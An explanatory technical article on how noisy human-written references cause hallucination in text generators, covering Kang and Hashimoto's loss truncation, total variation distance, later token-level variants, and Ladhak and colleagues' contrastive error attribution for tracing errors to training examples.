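# Tatsunori Hashimoto on hallucination from noisy training data: loss truncation and contrastive error attribution

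## How noisy references teach a model to invent facts

Text generators, such as news summarisers and headline writers, sometimes state things that their source does not support. Researchers call such output unfaithful, or a hallucination. Tatsunori Hashimoto, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University, has argued with several co-authors that this happens partly because many of the human-written examples in the training data contain facts that the source does not give. In his Stanford profile, Hashimoto describes his research as using tools from statistics to make machine learning systems more robust. His work on hallucination starts from the same concern with how much damage a minority of bad examples can do.

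Two papers build on this diagnosis. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed training that skips the examples a model predicts worst. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, proposed a way to trace a model's errors to the training examples that caused them. Both papers used models that are small by present standards. The 2020 paper mostly used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers, and the 2022 paper used BART, an early pretrained transformer.

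### Unfaithful and false

Each training example pairs a source x, such as a news article, with a reference y, the headline or summary that a person wrote for it. The model p̂(y|x) assigns a probability to every possible output for a given source. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities approximate p_ref(y|x), the distribution of what people write.

Most of the 2020 paper is about headlines from Gigaword, a news corpus. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, built the dataset by pairing each article's headline with only its first sentence. They removed pairs that shared no content words and pairs whose headline had a question mark, colon or byline, which left about 4 million. In one pair, the first sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new system for personal computers, its first in five years, and the headline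 is "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday".

The sentence doesn't mention Thursday, so the headline is unfaithful to the source that the model receives. The day may still be correct, since whoever wrote the headline had the whole story, and it may even appear in the article's second paragraph. An output is unfaithful when its source doesn't support it, whether or not it is true, and a faithful output can still be false if the source is wrong.

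A true fact in the training data can still teach a model to invent facts if the source doesn't support it. Kang and Hashimoto argue that a model that gives high probability to "Thursday" here must also add dates to other headlines. The first sentence contains no information about the day, so the model can at most learn how often each weekday appears. It therefore learns to add plausible dates that may be wrong.

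In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues describe a model that added a true fact and a false one in the same sentence. The source article, about the London mayoral election, did not give the year, but the human summary gave it as 2016. A fine-tuned GPT model also wrote "2016", which was correct, but it named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Across the systems they tested, more than 90% of the information that was not in the source was wrong. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition if it is true, though they note that the field has no consensus on this. Both of Hashimoto's papers use the stricter standard and check outputs against the source.

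### Log loss and its sensitivity to outliers

Standard training minimises the log loss, which for one example is

−log p̂(y|x),

minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference. With natural logarithms, a reference with probability 0.5 costs 0.69. A reference with probability 0.000001 costs 13.8, about twenty times as much. There is no ceiling: as the probability approaches zero the cost goes to infinity. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out an odd consequence. Take a perfect model and remove its ability to produce one single test sentence. Its perplexity, a standard score computed from log loss, becomes infinite, although the model is still almost perfect.

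Log loss has a close link to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p_ref‖p̂) = −E[log p̂(y|x)] + E[log p_ref(y|x)],

where E is the average over references. The first term is the log loss. The second depends only on what people wrote, so training cannot change it, and minimising log loss therefore also minimises KL divergence. The minimum, zero, comes when the model matches the references exactly, and that includes their noise. If a third of the human headlines add facts, a model that reaches the minimum adds facts in a third of its own.

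Kang and Hashimoto use a case much simpler than text to illustrate what happens when a model does not match its data perfectly. Most of the data form a bell-shaped group around zero, and a smaller group, representing the invalid references, lies some way to the right. The model is a single Gaussian (a bell curve), so it cannot cover both groups without also covering the gap between them. Minimising log loss puts the peak of the curve at about 3, where the data are sparse.

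For a curve of fixed width, log loss grows with the squared distance from each data point to the curve's centre, so the centre with the lowest total loss is the average of the data. If 80% of the data lie around 0 and 20% around 15, the centre is at 3. If the outliers move out to 30, the centre moves to 6, even though the other 80% of the data have not changed. If training can also adjust the width, the curve flattens out over both groups, as Ji, Ke and colleagues found in a similar exercise in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023). In Kang and Hashimoto's example, keeping only the model's most likely output does not help, because the peak is in the wrong place.

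A neural network is far more flexible than the single bell curve in the analogy, and it can represent both headlines that keep to the source and headlines that add to it. It may therefore fail by learning additions as a normal part of writing headlines, rather than by landing in the gap between the two kinds.

### Total variation distance

Kang and Hashimoto's preferred measure of fit is the total variation (TV) distance. For a given source it is

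TV = ½ Σ |p_ref(y|x) − p̂(y|x)|,

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they have no output in common.

Total variation (TV) distance can also be understood through a classification task, which Hashimoto and colleagues described in 2019. A fair coin flip decides whether a classifier sees a human reference or a model output, and the classifier guesses which it saw. If the best possible classifier has error rate e, then TV = 1 − 2e. An error rate of 50%, which is no better than chance, gives a TV distance of 0, and an error rate of 40% gives 0.2. This is why the papers also call the measure distinguishability.

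Noise can change a model's TV distance by no more than its share of the data, so if 1% of the references are noise, the change is at most 0.01, however bizarre the noise is. A model that fits the other 99% perfectly and gives the noise zero probability has a TV distance of 0.01 and an infinite KL divergence. In the bell-curve case above, with each group and the model one unit wide, the TV distance from the data is 0.20 for a curve centred on 0 and about 0.88 for a curve centred on 3. Minimising TV therefore keeps the curve on the main group, and moving the outliers from 15 to 30 makes practically no difference.

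Ji and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing gradients, which determine how a training example changes the model. Under log loss, the gradient has a factor of 1/p̂(y|x). Under TV distance, the factor is 1/p_ref(y|x) while the model gives the example too little probability, and zero once it gives enough. So while the probability is too low, an example's gradient under TV is p̂/p_ref times its gradient under log loss. If people write a noisy reference with probability 0.01 and the model gives it probability 0.000001, its gradient under TV is one ten-thousandth as large.

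TV distance penalises a model only slightly for ignoring a small group of odd references, whereas log loss penalises it heavily. But minimising TV distance doesn't necessarily filter out noise, because a model that copies the references exactly, including their invented facts, also has a TV distance of zero.

The two quantities are related by Pinsker's inequality:

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_ref‖p̂).

A low KL divergence thus guarantees a low TV distance. For example, a KL of 0.02 means that TV is at most 0.1. Kang and Hashimoto use this to explain why log loss works well on tasks with little uncertainty. But a high KL does not guarantee a high TV. And because TV can never exceed 1, the inequality gives no information about TV once KL reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. A few references to which the model assigns near-zero probability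 are enough to push KL above 2.

Why not train on TV distance directly, then? There are several obstacles:

- The formula needs p_ref(y|x), the probability that people would write a given output. A dataset contains only samples of what they wrote, often a single one per source.
- Log loss splits into a sum over words, which makes it easy to compute and optimise. TV distance compares whole outputs. Ji and colleagues note that treating it as a reward for complete sequences gives noisy and sparse training signals.
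- One could train a classifier to play the guessing game and train the generator against it, as generative adversarial networks do. Text is so high-dimensional that a good classifier may be about as hard to build as a good generator, and Kang and Hashimoto report that such methods had yet to match even plain log loss.

Their way round this is to keep log loss but compute it on a trimmed version of the data.

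### How much noise the datasets contain

This matters in practice only if real references are noisy and the noise drives up the loss. To check, Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 Gigaword headlines by hand into those that follow directly from the first sentence and those that require new facts, then computed the log loss of each headline under a standard model.

Of the 300 headlines, 35% needed new facts, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the rest. If the losses use natural logarithms, this gap of 13.8 means that the model typically gave a headline with new facts about a millionth of the probability it gave one without. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts.

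The category is fairly broad. One sentence in the sample says that Donna Shalala is sporting a mustache to promote public health, and its headline is "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows". Kang and Hashimoto count the milk and the raised eyebrows as new facts. A model couldn't predict the milk from that sentence alone, even if a reader might call the headline a joke.

Other datasets have comparable or worse problems. XSum pairs each BBC article with the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for it. These sentences often include background that the article does not repeat, and Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the 500 references they examined. Because of that rate, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) avoided XSum in *Faithful or Extractive?* and used Gigaword instead. In E2E, crowd workers turned lists of restaurant attributes into descriptions. Dušek, Howcroft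 and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, put the noisy share at up to 40%.

| Dataset | Source | Reference | Noisy references | What counts as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | First sentence of a news article | Headline | 35% of 300 (Kang and Hashimoto) | New facts |
| XSum | BBC article | Introductory sentence | 76.9% of 500 (Maynez and colleagues) | Any words that all three annotators marked as unsupported |
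| E2E | List of restaurant attributes | Crowd worker's description | Up to 40% (Dušek and colleagues) | Added or omitted information |

These percentages measure different things. The E2E figure includes omissions as well as invented facts, so a description counts as noisy if it leaves out the price range or places a riverside café in the city centre.

The headline count shows that noise and high loss go together in the training references, but not that the noise causes a model's errors. Some of the association could come from length or wording. Log loss adds up over words, so a long headline has a higher loss than a short one whatever its content, and unusual but faithful wording also raises the loss. A common kind of invention, meanwhile, can add little loss. If a model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.05 at the end of a headline, the word adds only 3.0.

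Comparing references with model outputs gives a little evidence about cause. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found information from outside the article in 73.1% of the human references and in 63% to 72% of the summaries from four models, as one would expect if the models had learned to add it from the data. However, misstatements of what the article does say appeared in 7.4% of the references but in 17% to 20% of the model summaries, and Maynez and colleagues blame shortcomings of the models for part of the problem.

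A proper test changes the data and retrains the model, as Dušek and colleagues did for E2E. They kept the human descriptions, used hand-written matching rules to make the attribute lists agree with them, and trained the same generators on the old and new pairs. For a basic generator, errors fell from 15.94% of attributes to 0.97% on the original test set. So noisy data can cause errors, but nearly all of the errors that disappeared were omissions. Added information was rare to begin with, and its rate changed only slightly and inconsistently, rising from 0.06% to 0.20% of attributes on the original test set and falling from 0.34% to 0.17% on a cleaned one.

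## Loss truncation: ignoring the examples a model finds hardest

Loss truncation keeps log loss as the training objective but skips the fraction c of examples with the highest loss. In the bell-curve case, where a fifth of the data are outliers, ordinary training puts the centre of the curve at 3. A typical point in the main group is then 3 away from the centre and a typical outlier is 12 away, so the outliers have by far the highest loss. With c = 0.2, training drops them and the centre moves to about 0. In a similar example, Kang and Hashimoto found that truncated loss and TV distance gave nearly identical best centres.

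### A bound on TV distance

Their theoretical result concerns what remains after removing a fraction c of the references. Call the remaining distribution p_t and the removed part q, so that p_ref = (1 − c)p_t + cq. Proposition 1 holds for any such removal:

TV(p̂, p_ref)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t‖p̂) + 2c + c².

The proof takes three steps.

1. Removing a fraction c cannot move a distribution far. Since p_t − p_ref = c(p_t − q), the TV distance between p_t and p_ref is at most c.
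2. By the triangle inequality, TV(p̂, p_ref) ≤ TV(p̂, p_t) + c. Pinsker's inequality limits the first term to √(½ KL(p_t‖p̂)).
3. Squaring the right-hand side of step 2 gives TV(p̂, p_t)² + 2c·TV(p̂, p_t) + c². The first term is at most ½ KL(p_t‖p̂), and the middle one is at most 2c because TV never exceeds 1.

Suppose a model fits 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% probability zero. Its TV distance is 0.1 and its KL divergence is infinite, so Pinsker's inequality alone gives no useful bound. With c = 0.1 and the zero-probability references removed, KL(p_t‖p̂) is zero and the proposition gives TV² ≤ 0.21, or TV ≤ 0.46. This bound is finite, but more than four times the true value. The slack comes from step 3, since step 2 gives exactly 0.1.

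On Gigaword, however, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, so 2c + c² is 1.56. Because TV cannot exceed 1, the proposition gives no information about the model at this value of c, or at any value above about 0.41. The inequality in step 2 is still informative at c = 0.6 if KL(p_t‖p̂) is below 0.32. If it were 0.02, for example, TV would be at most 0.7.

Checking whether a headline model meets that condition is hard because p_t is unknown. The log loss on the remaining examples is an upper bound on KL(p_t‖p̂), but a very loose one, since even the headlines without new facts had an average loss of 20.5. The proposition is therefore a reason to try truncation, but it is little help in judging how good a particular headline model is.

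### Training and sampling

The proposition also leaves open which examples to remove. Searching through every possible subset is infeasible, so Kang and Hashimoto remove those with the highest log loss, which in their hand-sorted sample of 300 were mostly headlines with new facts. Training on Gigaword runs as follows:

1. Train on all the data with ordinary log loss for 100,000 steps. Kang and Hashimoto call this hotstarting.
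2. Keep a histogram of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and, every 10,000 examples, recompute the 1 − c quantile. At c = 0.6 this is the loss that 40% of examples fall below.
3. For another 100,000 steps, set the loss to zero on every example above that threshold, so that it no longer changes the model.

Hotstarting keeps truncation from discarding valid headlines more or less at random early in training, when the losses are uninformative. It also lets the model learn fluency from flawed examples before truncation begins, since a headline with an invented weekday is still grammatical. Because the threshold and the losses keep changing, an example skipped at one point in training can come back later.

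The paper's algorithm defines c as the fraction of examples to drop, and Ji and colleagues interpret it the same way. At c = 0.6, the second phase skips 60% of the headlines, although only about 35% contain new facts. Even if truncation caught every noisy headline, it would also skip valid headlines making up about 25% of the data. The method never compares a headline with its source, so it cannot distinguish an invented fact from an unusual but faithful phrase.

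Kang and Hashimoto add a second filter, rejection sampling, for users who want only safe outputs. It generates N headlines for an article, keeps the fraction α with the lowest log loss, and picks one of those at random. With N = 100 and α = 0.1, it picks from the ten most probable headlines. For an article about two bird flu cases in Turkey, it selected "Two reported positive for bird flu in Eastern Turkey" and rejected "Two officials fail to get good for bird flu in Eastern Turkey".

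### Results on Gigaword

The main experiment compared LSTM headline-generation models trained with and without truncation, for the same total number of steps. Kang and Hashimoto measured distinguishability with HUSE, a score that Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in 2019. Nine crowd workers rate how typical each headline is. A classifier then tries to separate human from generated headlines, using only those ratings and the probability the model gives each headline. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. Two other scores measure quality and diversity separately.

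Two workers rated each headline's factuality on a five-category scale, based on how much of its information appeared in the article. Both evaluations used 312 articles.

| System | HUSE | Quality | Diversity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | not rated |
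| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Human headlines | – | – | – | 3.63 |

Truncation raised HUSE from 0.55 to 0.58, which corresponds to lowering the estimated TV distance from 0.45 to 0.42. The gain is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Quality improved more clearly, but diversity fell somewhat. Top-k and top-p sampling, two common ways of excluding unlikely words, reached similar quality with the ordinary model (0.73 and 0.67), but they lost so much diversity that their HUSE was only 0.32.

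With rejection sampling, the truncated model got a factuality score of 3.79, beating both beam search, a standard method that looks for a highly probable headline, and the human headlines. About a third of the human headlines contain facts that the source lacks, and the raters marked those down. A model that trains mostly on predictable headlines, and then outputs only its most probable ones, seldom adds a weekday or a joke that isn't in the source. The raters checked only whether the source supported the headline, so a dull headline that repeats half of the source sentence could get full marks.

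It isn't clear how much of the 0.28 gain over beam search comes from truncation and how much from rejection sampling. Kang and Hashimoto did not have workers rate the factuality of the truncated model's output without rejection sampling, and they did not try rejection sampling on the ordinary model.

Rejection sampling also greatly reduces diversity. The entropy of the output, which measures how varied it is, fell from 17.93 to 3.84. If these figures use natural logarithms, that is like going from a choice among about 60 million equally likely headlines per article to a choice among fewer than 50. A HUSE of 0.04 means that the classifier is wrong only 2% of the time. Truncation was justified as a way to make model text harder to distinguish from human text, but the version that did best on factuality is almost perfectly distinguishable.

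Truncation also helped in a preliminary test on the E2E restaurant descriptions. It raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human references, from 0.64 to 0.72, and BLEU stayed between 0.69 and 0.72 for values of c from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Does truncation just make models copy more?

A summariser can avoid unsupported facts by copying its source. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak and colleagues tested whether this explains the gains from loss truncation and similar methods. Using BART instead of an LSTM, they measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the source. On Gigaword, loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.33% to 87.17%, as judged by three annotators on each of 200 articles. It also raised coverage from 76.12% to 79.55%.

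To see what copying alone would achieve, they sorted the training data into quartiles by the coverage of the references and trained a separate control model on each. The models for the two most extractive quartiles had coverage of 73.64% and 86.94%, and faithfulness of 86.67% and 89.17%. A straight line between them gives about 87.8% faithfulness at the coverage of loss truncation. That is 0.6 points more than loss truncation achieved, a gap too small to mean anything with 200 articles. A model trained on more extractive references, chosen without regard to loss, would thus do about as well.

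Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from extra copying, but their numbers allow another reading. At the coverage of the ordinary model, the same line gives 87.1%, which is 3.8 points above that model's actual score. Loss truncation closed most of this gap, although its extra copying corresponds to a gain of less than one point along the line. But the control models are not a neutral comparison, because the upper quartiles leave out the references with the most words from outside the source, which probably also have the most new facts. Selecting by word overlap may therefore be a crude noise filter, and on this evidence it works about as well as selecting by loss.

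On WikiHow, a dataset of how-to articles, the gain was smaller still, with faithfulness rising from 86.94% to 87.84% as coverage rose from 82.76% to 84.93%. Both trade-offs can be avoided. Ladhak and colleagues also trained a selector that takes the outputs of the four control models and picks the least extractive summary it classifies as faithful. On Gigaword, its faithfulness was 84.17%, slightly above the ordinary model's, with coverage of only 64.58%.

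### When noisy references are easy to predict

Truncation can only work if noisy references have higher losses than clean ones. Flores and Cohan (2024) checked this on five summarisation and text simplification datasets in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*. They fine-tuned a BART model and dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss. They defined the hallucination rate as the percentage of outputs that contain a name, number, date or (in medical text) condition missing from the source.

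| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Entity-level truncation | Average loss, noisy / clean references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 0.651 / 0.437 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 0.080 / 0.032 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 0.055 / 0.034 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 0.134 / 0.112 |
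| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 0.049 / 0.043 |

The last column shows losses after one pass through the data. Loss truncation helped a great deal on Cochrane, where many references state that the evidence is current to a certain date although the source gives no date. Ordinary models learned the phrase and filled in wrong dates. Truncation barely helped on XSum, where noisy and clean references had nearly equal losses. ASSET fits this pattern less well, since its noisy references had clearly higher losses than its clean ones, but truncation still helped little.

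XSum was a hard case for two other reasons. First, 83 of 100 sampled XSum references contained unsupported entities, so even a perfect filter that removed 20 of those 83 would leave 63 noisy references among the remaining 80. Second, Flores and Cohan started from a BART model that had already been trained on XSum's noisy references before truncation began.

They fix this by ranking examples by the loss on entities alone, since ordinary words make up most of a reference and their losses obscure those of the entities. On Cochrane, unsupported entities had an average loss of 1.59 per token (a word or piece of a word), against 0.33 for supported ones. Entity-level truncation cut the hallucination rate there to 20.6%, but ROUGE, another measure of overlap with the references, fell from 44.7 under ordinary training to 21.8, so the model's summaries were quite different from the references. On XSum,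 unsupported entities had a lower average loss than supported ones, 0.95 against 1.35, which is the opposite of what the method relies on.

Flores and Cohan also cleaned the data directly, using software that checks whether entities in the reference appear in the source. Deleting the sentences that failed this check cut the rate on CNN/DailyMail to 32.0%, far below the rate with either form of truncation. On XSum, deleting every example that failed removed almost half of the training set, and the rate was still 69.3%.

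### Truncating words instead of examples

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* that a noisy 20-word reference summary might contain only three or four wrong words, too few to show up clearly in its average loss. They therefore applied truncation to individual tokens instead of whole examples. They trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 steps ignored the half of tokens with the highest loss.

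According to an automatic factuality checker, this reduced errors without more copying, while dropping whole summaries did no better than ordinary training. Goyal and colleagues also found that models learn to copy early in training and learn unsupported facts later, which supports starting truncation only after a period of normal training. In one XSum reference, a rugby player is named Jack Lam and has a contract until 2018, but the article mentions neither his first name nor that date. The method soon excluded "Jack", "until" and "2018" from training. It kept "year" in "two-year", though the contract's length was also unsupported, because "year" is easy to guess after "two".

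A softer version, by Ji and colleagues, is called TaiLr. Instead of dropping tokens, it multiplies the log loss of each by

p / (γ + (1 − γ)p),

where p is the probability that the model gives the token and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 this is ordinary training. At γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 keeps 91% of its weight and a token with probability 0.01 keeps 9%. On Gigaword, TaiLr scored slightly higher than loss truncation on ROUGE, 36.24 against 35.85, though that measures similarity to the noisy references rather than faithfulness.

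Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem with loss truncation when they trained BART to write stories. Truncation threw out the long examples, which tend to have the highest losses, and the model's stories became too short. The model scored 45.35 on Mauve, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human text, compared with 56.42 for ordinary training and 64.64 for TaiLr.

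A high loss can also mean that there were many good ways to continue. If the reference word is "house", a model may have spread its probability over "building", "hotel" and "mansion", and none of these is an error. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate such cases from noise by using the whole predicted distribution. The error norm is the Euclidean distance between that distribution and one that puts all the probability on the reference token. Suppose the reference token has probability 0.01, a loss of 4.6. If the other 99% is spread evenly over 99 tokens, the error norm is 0.995. If it is all on one token, the norm is 1.40, close to the maximum of 1.41. Truncating by error norm therefore drops tokens where the model was confident in a different token.

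Li and colleagues marked the individual hallucinated tokens in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines and found that the error norm separated them from clean tokens better than loss did. They also added noise to translation data by copying English sentences into the French side. When the noise equaled half the original data, BLEU was 28.6 for ordinary training, 29.4 for loss truncation, 30.3 for TaiLr and 32.4 for error norm truncation. At 10% noise, ordinary training did best, with 34.9 against 33.2 for loss truncation, so truncation can lower translation quality more than a small amount of noise does.

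This method would probably miss invented weekdays. If a model gives each of the seven days a probability of 1/7, the error norm of "Thursday" is only 0.93, lower than in the harmless case above, because no other day has a high probability.

### Fine-tuning large language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to large language models, mostly to improve reasoning. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to maths problems and ignored every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.16 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 22.67 when trained with ordinary log loss. Minimising 1 − p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives it, did almost as well, at 36.51. This loss equals the TV distance between the model's prediction and a distribution with all its probability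 on the reference token, so it is close to the objective that Kang and Hashimoto thought impractical for whole texts.

The benefit depended on how well the model already predicted the training data. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the tokens of the maths solutions an average probability of about 0.8. For medical reasoning the average was about 0.5, and minimising 1 − p made no clear difference. For puzzles of a kind absent from the models' earlier training it was about 0.01, and ordinary log loss worked better. A low probability is a plausible sign of noise when a model already predicts the data well, but a model new to the task gives low probability to nearly everything worth learning.

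*ProFit* (2026) likewise reports that ignoring low-probability tokens worked better than training on all tokens at every threshold tested, though it treats those tokens mainly as variation in wording rather than as errors. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) proposes giving less weight both to tokens to which the model gives very little probability and to tokens it already predicts well. These results concern whether answers are correct, and none shows that a summariser would stay closer to its source.

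Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) show a more direct link to hallucination in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it could answer before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those other questions peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new answers. When they left the unfamiliar facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed stable. This resembles loss truncation because the omitted answers would be hard for the model to predict, but here the answers were true. Skipping hard examples can therefore reduce errors even when the data contain no noise, but the model doesn't learn the facts in those examples.

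Kaplan and colleagues largely avoided this forgetting with self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model then learned almost as many of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

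## Contrastive error attribution: finding the examples behind an error

Contrastive error attribution (CEA) starts from a few known errors, whereas loss truncation uses no information about which errors a model makes. In their 2022 paper, Ladhak and colleagues argue that robust training is not a complete solution, because any large dataset will contain some mistakes that affect even the most robust method. They instead work on error tracing, the task of taking a handful of wrong outputs and finding the training examples whose removal, followed by retraining, would make the model produce correct ones.

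In principle, one could remove each training example in turn, retrain the model, and check whether the error persists. XSum has about 204,000 examples, so this would take about 204,000 training runs.

### Influence functions and TracIn

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining. For a training example (x′, y′) and an output y for a source x, it is

S = ∇ℓ(x′, y′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y),

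where ℓ is the log loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on (x′, y′) also lowers the loss on y, so the example makes y more probable. The term H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 100 million parameters it has 10¹⁶ entries, and any practical method has to approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do. TracIn, a popular alternative, drops the Hessian. It takes copies of the model saved during training and adds up

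η ∇ℓ(x′, y′) · ∇ℓ(x, y)

over them, where η is the learning rate at the time of each copy.

Removing the examples with the most influence on a wrong summary may not fix the error, because a summary has countless alternatives and the probability taken from one wrong summary may go to another. This obvious way to trace an error makes sense in a task with only two possible answers, where lowering the probability of the wrong answer raises that of the right one.

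Suppose a model generates "China have reached the quarter-finals" about an England match. Training on an accurate report of another football match makes that sentence more probable because the report contains similar phrases, but removing the report would make the correct sentence less probable too. CEA therefore subtracts an example's influence on the corrected output from its influence on the wrong one. The accurate report scores near zero because it supports both sentences about equally, while a reference with "China" where its article has "England" scores much higher.

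### The algorithm

CEA runs as follows:

1. Collect a few errors of one kind and edit each as little as possible. For example, Ladhak and colleagues changed "Michael Mewshaw travel article on Naples, Italy" to "Travel article on Naples, Italy", because the source did not mention Mewshaw. Many other summaries would also be correct, but further changes in wording would blur the comparison.
2. Take a few gradient steps from the trained model towards the corrected outputs. Go back to the same starting point and take as many steps towards the wrong outputs. This gives two slightly different models.
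3. Compute the loss of every training example under both models. Its score is the loss under the model trained on corrections minus the loss under the model trained on errors.
4. Train a classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and use it to rank the whole training set.
5. Remove the top-ranked examples and retrain.

Suppose a reference has a loss of 2.1 under the model trained on corrections and 1.6 under the one trained on errors. Its score is the difference, +0.5, and it is suspect because training on corrections instead of errors made it harder to predict. A reference with losses of 1.5 and 1.7 scores −0.2 and is not suspect.

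The link to influence is easiest to see when each model takes a single step. If ŷ is the wrong output and y the corrected one, the score is then approximately

η ∇ℓ(x′, y′) · [∇ℓ(x, ŷ) − ∇ℓ(x, y)],

which is the difference between two TracIn terms. With several steps, CEA measures the actual change in loss instead of relying on this approximation. It is also cheaper than TracIn, which needs a separate gradient for every training example, whereas CEA only needs each example's loss under two models.

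The method uses a classifier because scores for individual examples are noisy. Ladhak and colleagues found that the raw scores are very precise at the top of the ranking but become less precise after about half of the errors have been found. A classifier can learn what the clearest cases have in common and recognise it in other examples.

### Planted errors

Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum so that they would know which examples a detection method should find. Where an article and its reference both mentioned England, they changed England to China in the reference with probability 0.5. They did the same with three other pairs of places. Each swap affected between 722 and 2,383 references, or 0.35% to 1.17% of the data. They then trained a BART model, picked five of the resulting errors for each pair, and corrected them by restoring the original name.

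The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. This score is 100 if every planted error ranks above every other example, and a random ranking scores roughly the percentage of examples that are planted errors. BM25 is a standard keyword search, and BARTScore here refers to a method that compares the model's internal representations.

| Method | England to China | Wales to Scotland | Australia to France | London to Belfast | Mean |
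|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BM25 | 31.65 | 7.70 | 9.60 | 2.70 | 12.91 |
| BARTScore | 8.96 | 1.25 | 2.07 | 3.39 | 3.91 |
| TracIn | 5.70 | 2.66 | 2.44 | 2.05 | 3.21 |
| CEA | 94.14 | 90.32 | 91.73 | 96.40 | 93.15 |

Most of the gain comes from the contrast. On the London–Belfast swap, CEA scored 96.40 in full, 86.47 without the classifier and 17.72 without the contrast. The paper's discussion suggests that the last system also lacked the classifier. If so, removing the contrast lowered the score from 86.47 to 17.72. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2.05 to 86.83, so replacing gradient products with actual gradient steps adds only about ten points.

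The exact settings matter less. Without the classifier, using fifteen errors instead of five raised the score on the Wales–Scotland swap from 68.55 to 72.27. Starting the gradient steps from different saved copies of the model gave scores between 77 and 86, and an early copy scored highest.

Planted swaps are close to an ideal case for CEA, however, because they are more uniform than errors in real references. Thousands of references contain exactly the same mistake, and the five corrections undo exactly that mistake.

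### Hallucinated names and wrong restaurant details

The first real test used summaries of New York Times articles. Ladhak and colleagues trained a larger BART model and used spaCy, a software library that tags names, to find summaries that named people the article did not. They edited 20 of these summaries, ran CEA, removed the top-ranked training examples and retrained. The oracle used spaCy to remove every training example whose reference summary named a person missing from the article.

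| Method | Examples removed | Summaries with hallucinated names | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Oracle | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| BM25 | 20,000 | 16.04% | 44.22 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| BARTScore | 20,000 | 15.00% | 44.28 |
| BARTScore | 50,000 | 14.27% | 43.11 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16% | 43.16 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| CEA | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
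| CEA | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |

With 50,000 examples removed, CEA cut hallucinated names by about 70% and outperformed the oracle, though overlap with the references fell by two points. It did so even though its detection was much weaker than on the planted errors. Measured against spaCy's labels, its area under the precision–recall curve was 44.72, compared with 17.75 for a random ranking and about 21 to 22 for the other methods.

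The chance score roughly equals the share of training references with a hallucinated name. That share, 17.75%, is almost the same as the 18.05% of summaries in which the ordinary model hallucinated a name, as one would expect from training on log loss.

The same share implies a training set of about 130,000 examples, so removing 50,000 discards almost 40% of it. Because spaCy flagged hallucinated names in only about 23,000 references, at least 27,000 of the removed examples had none that it detected.

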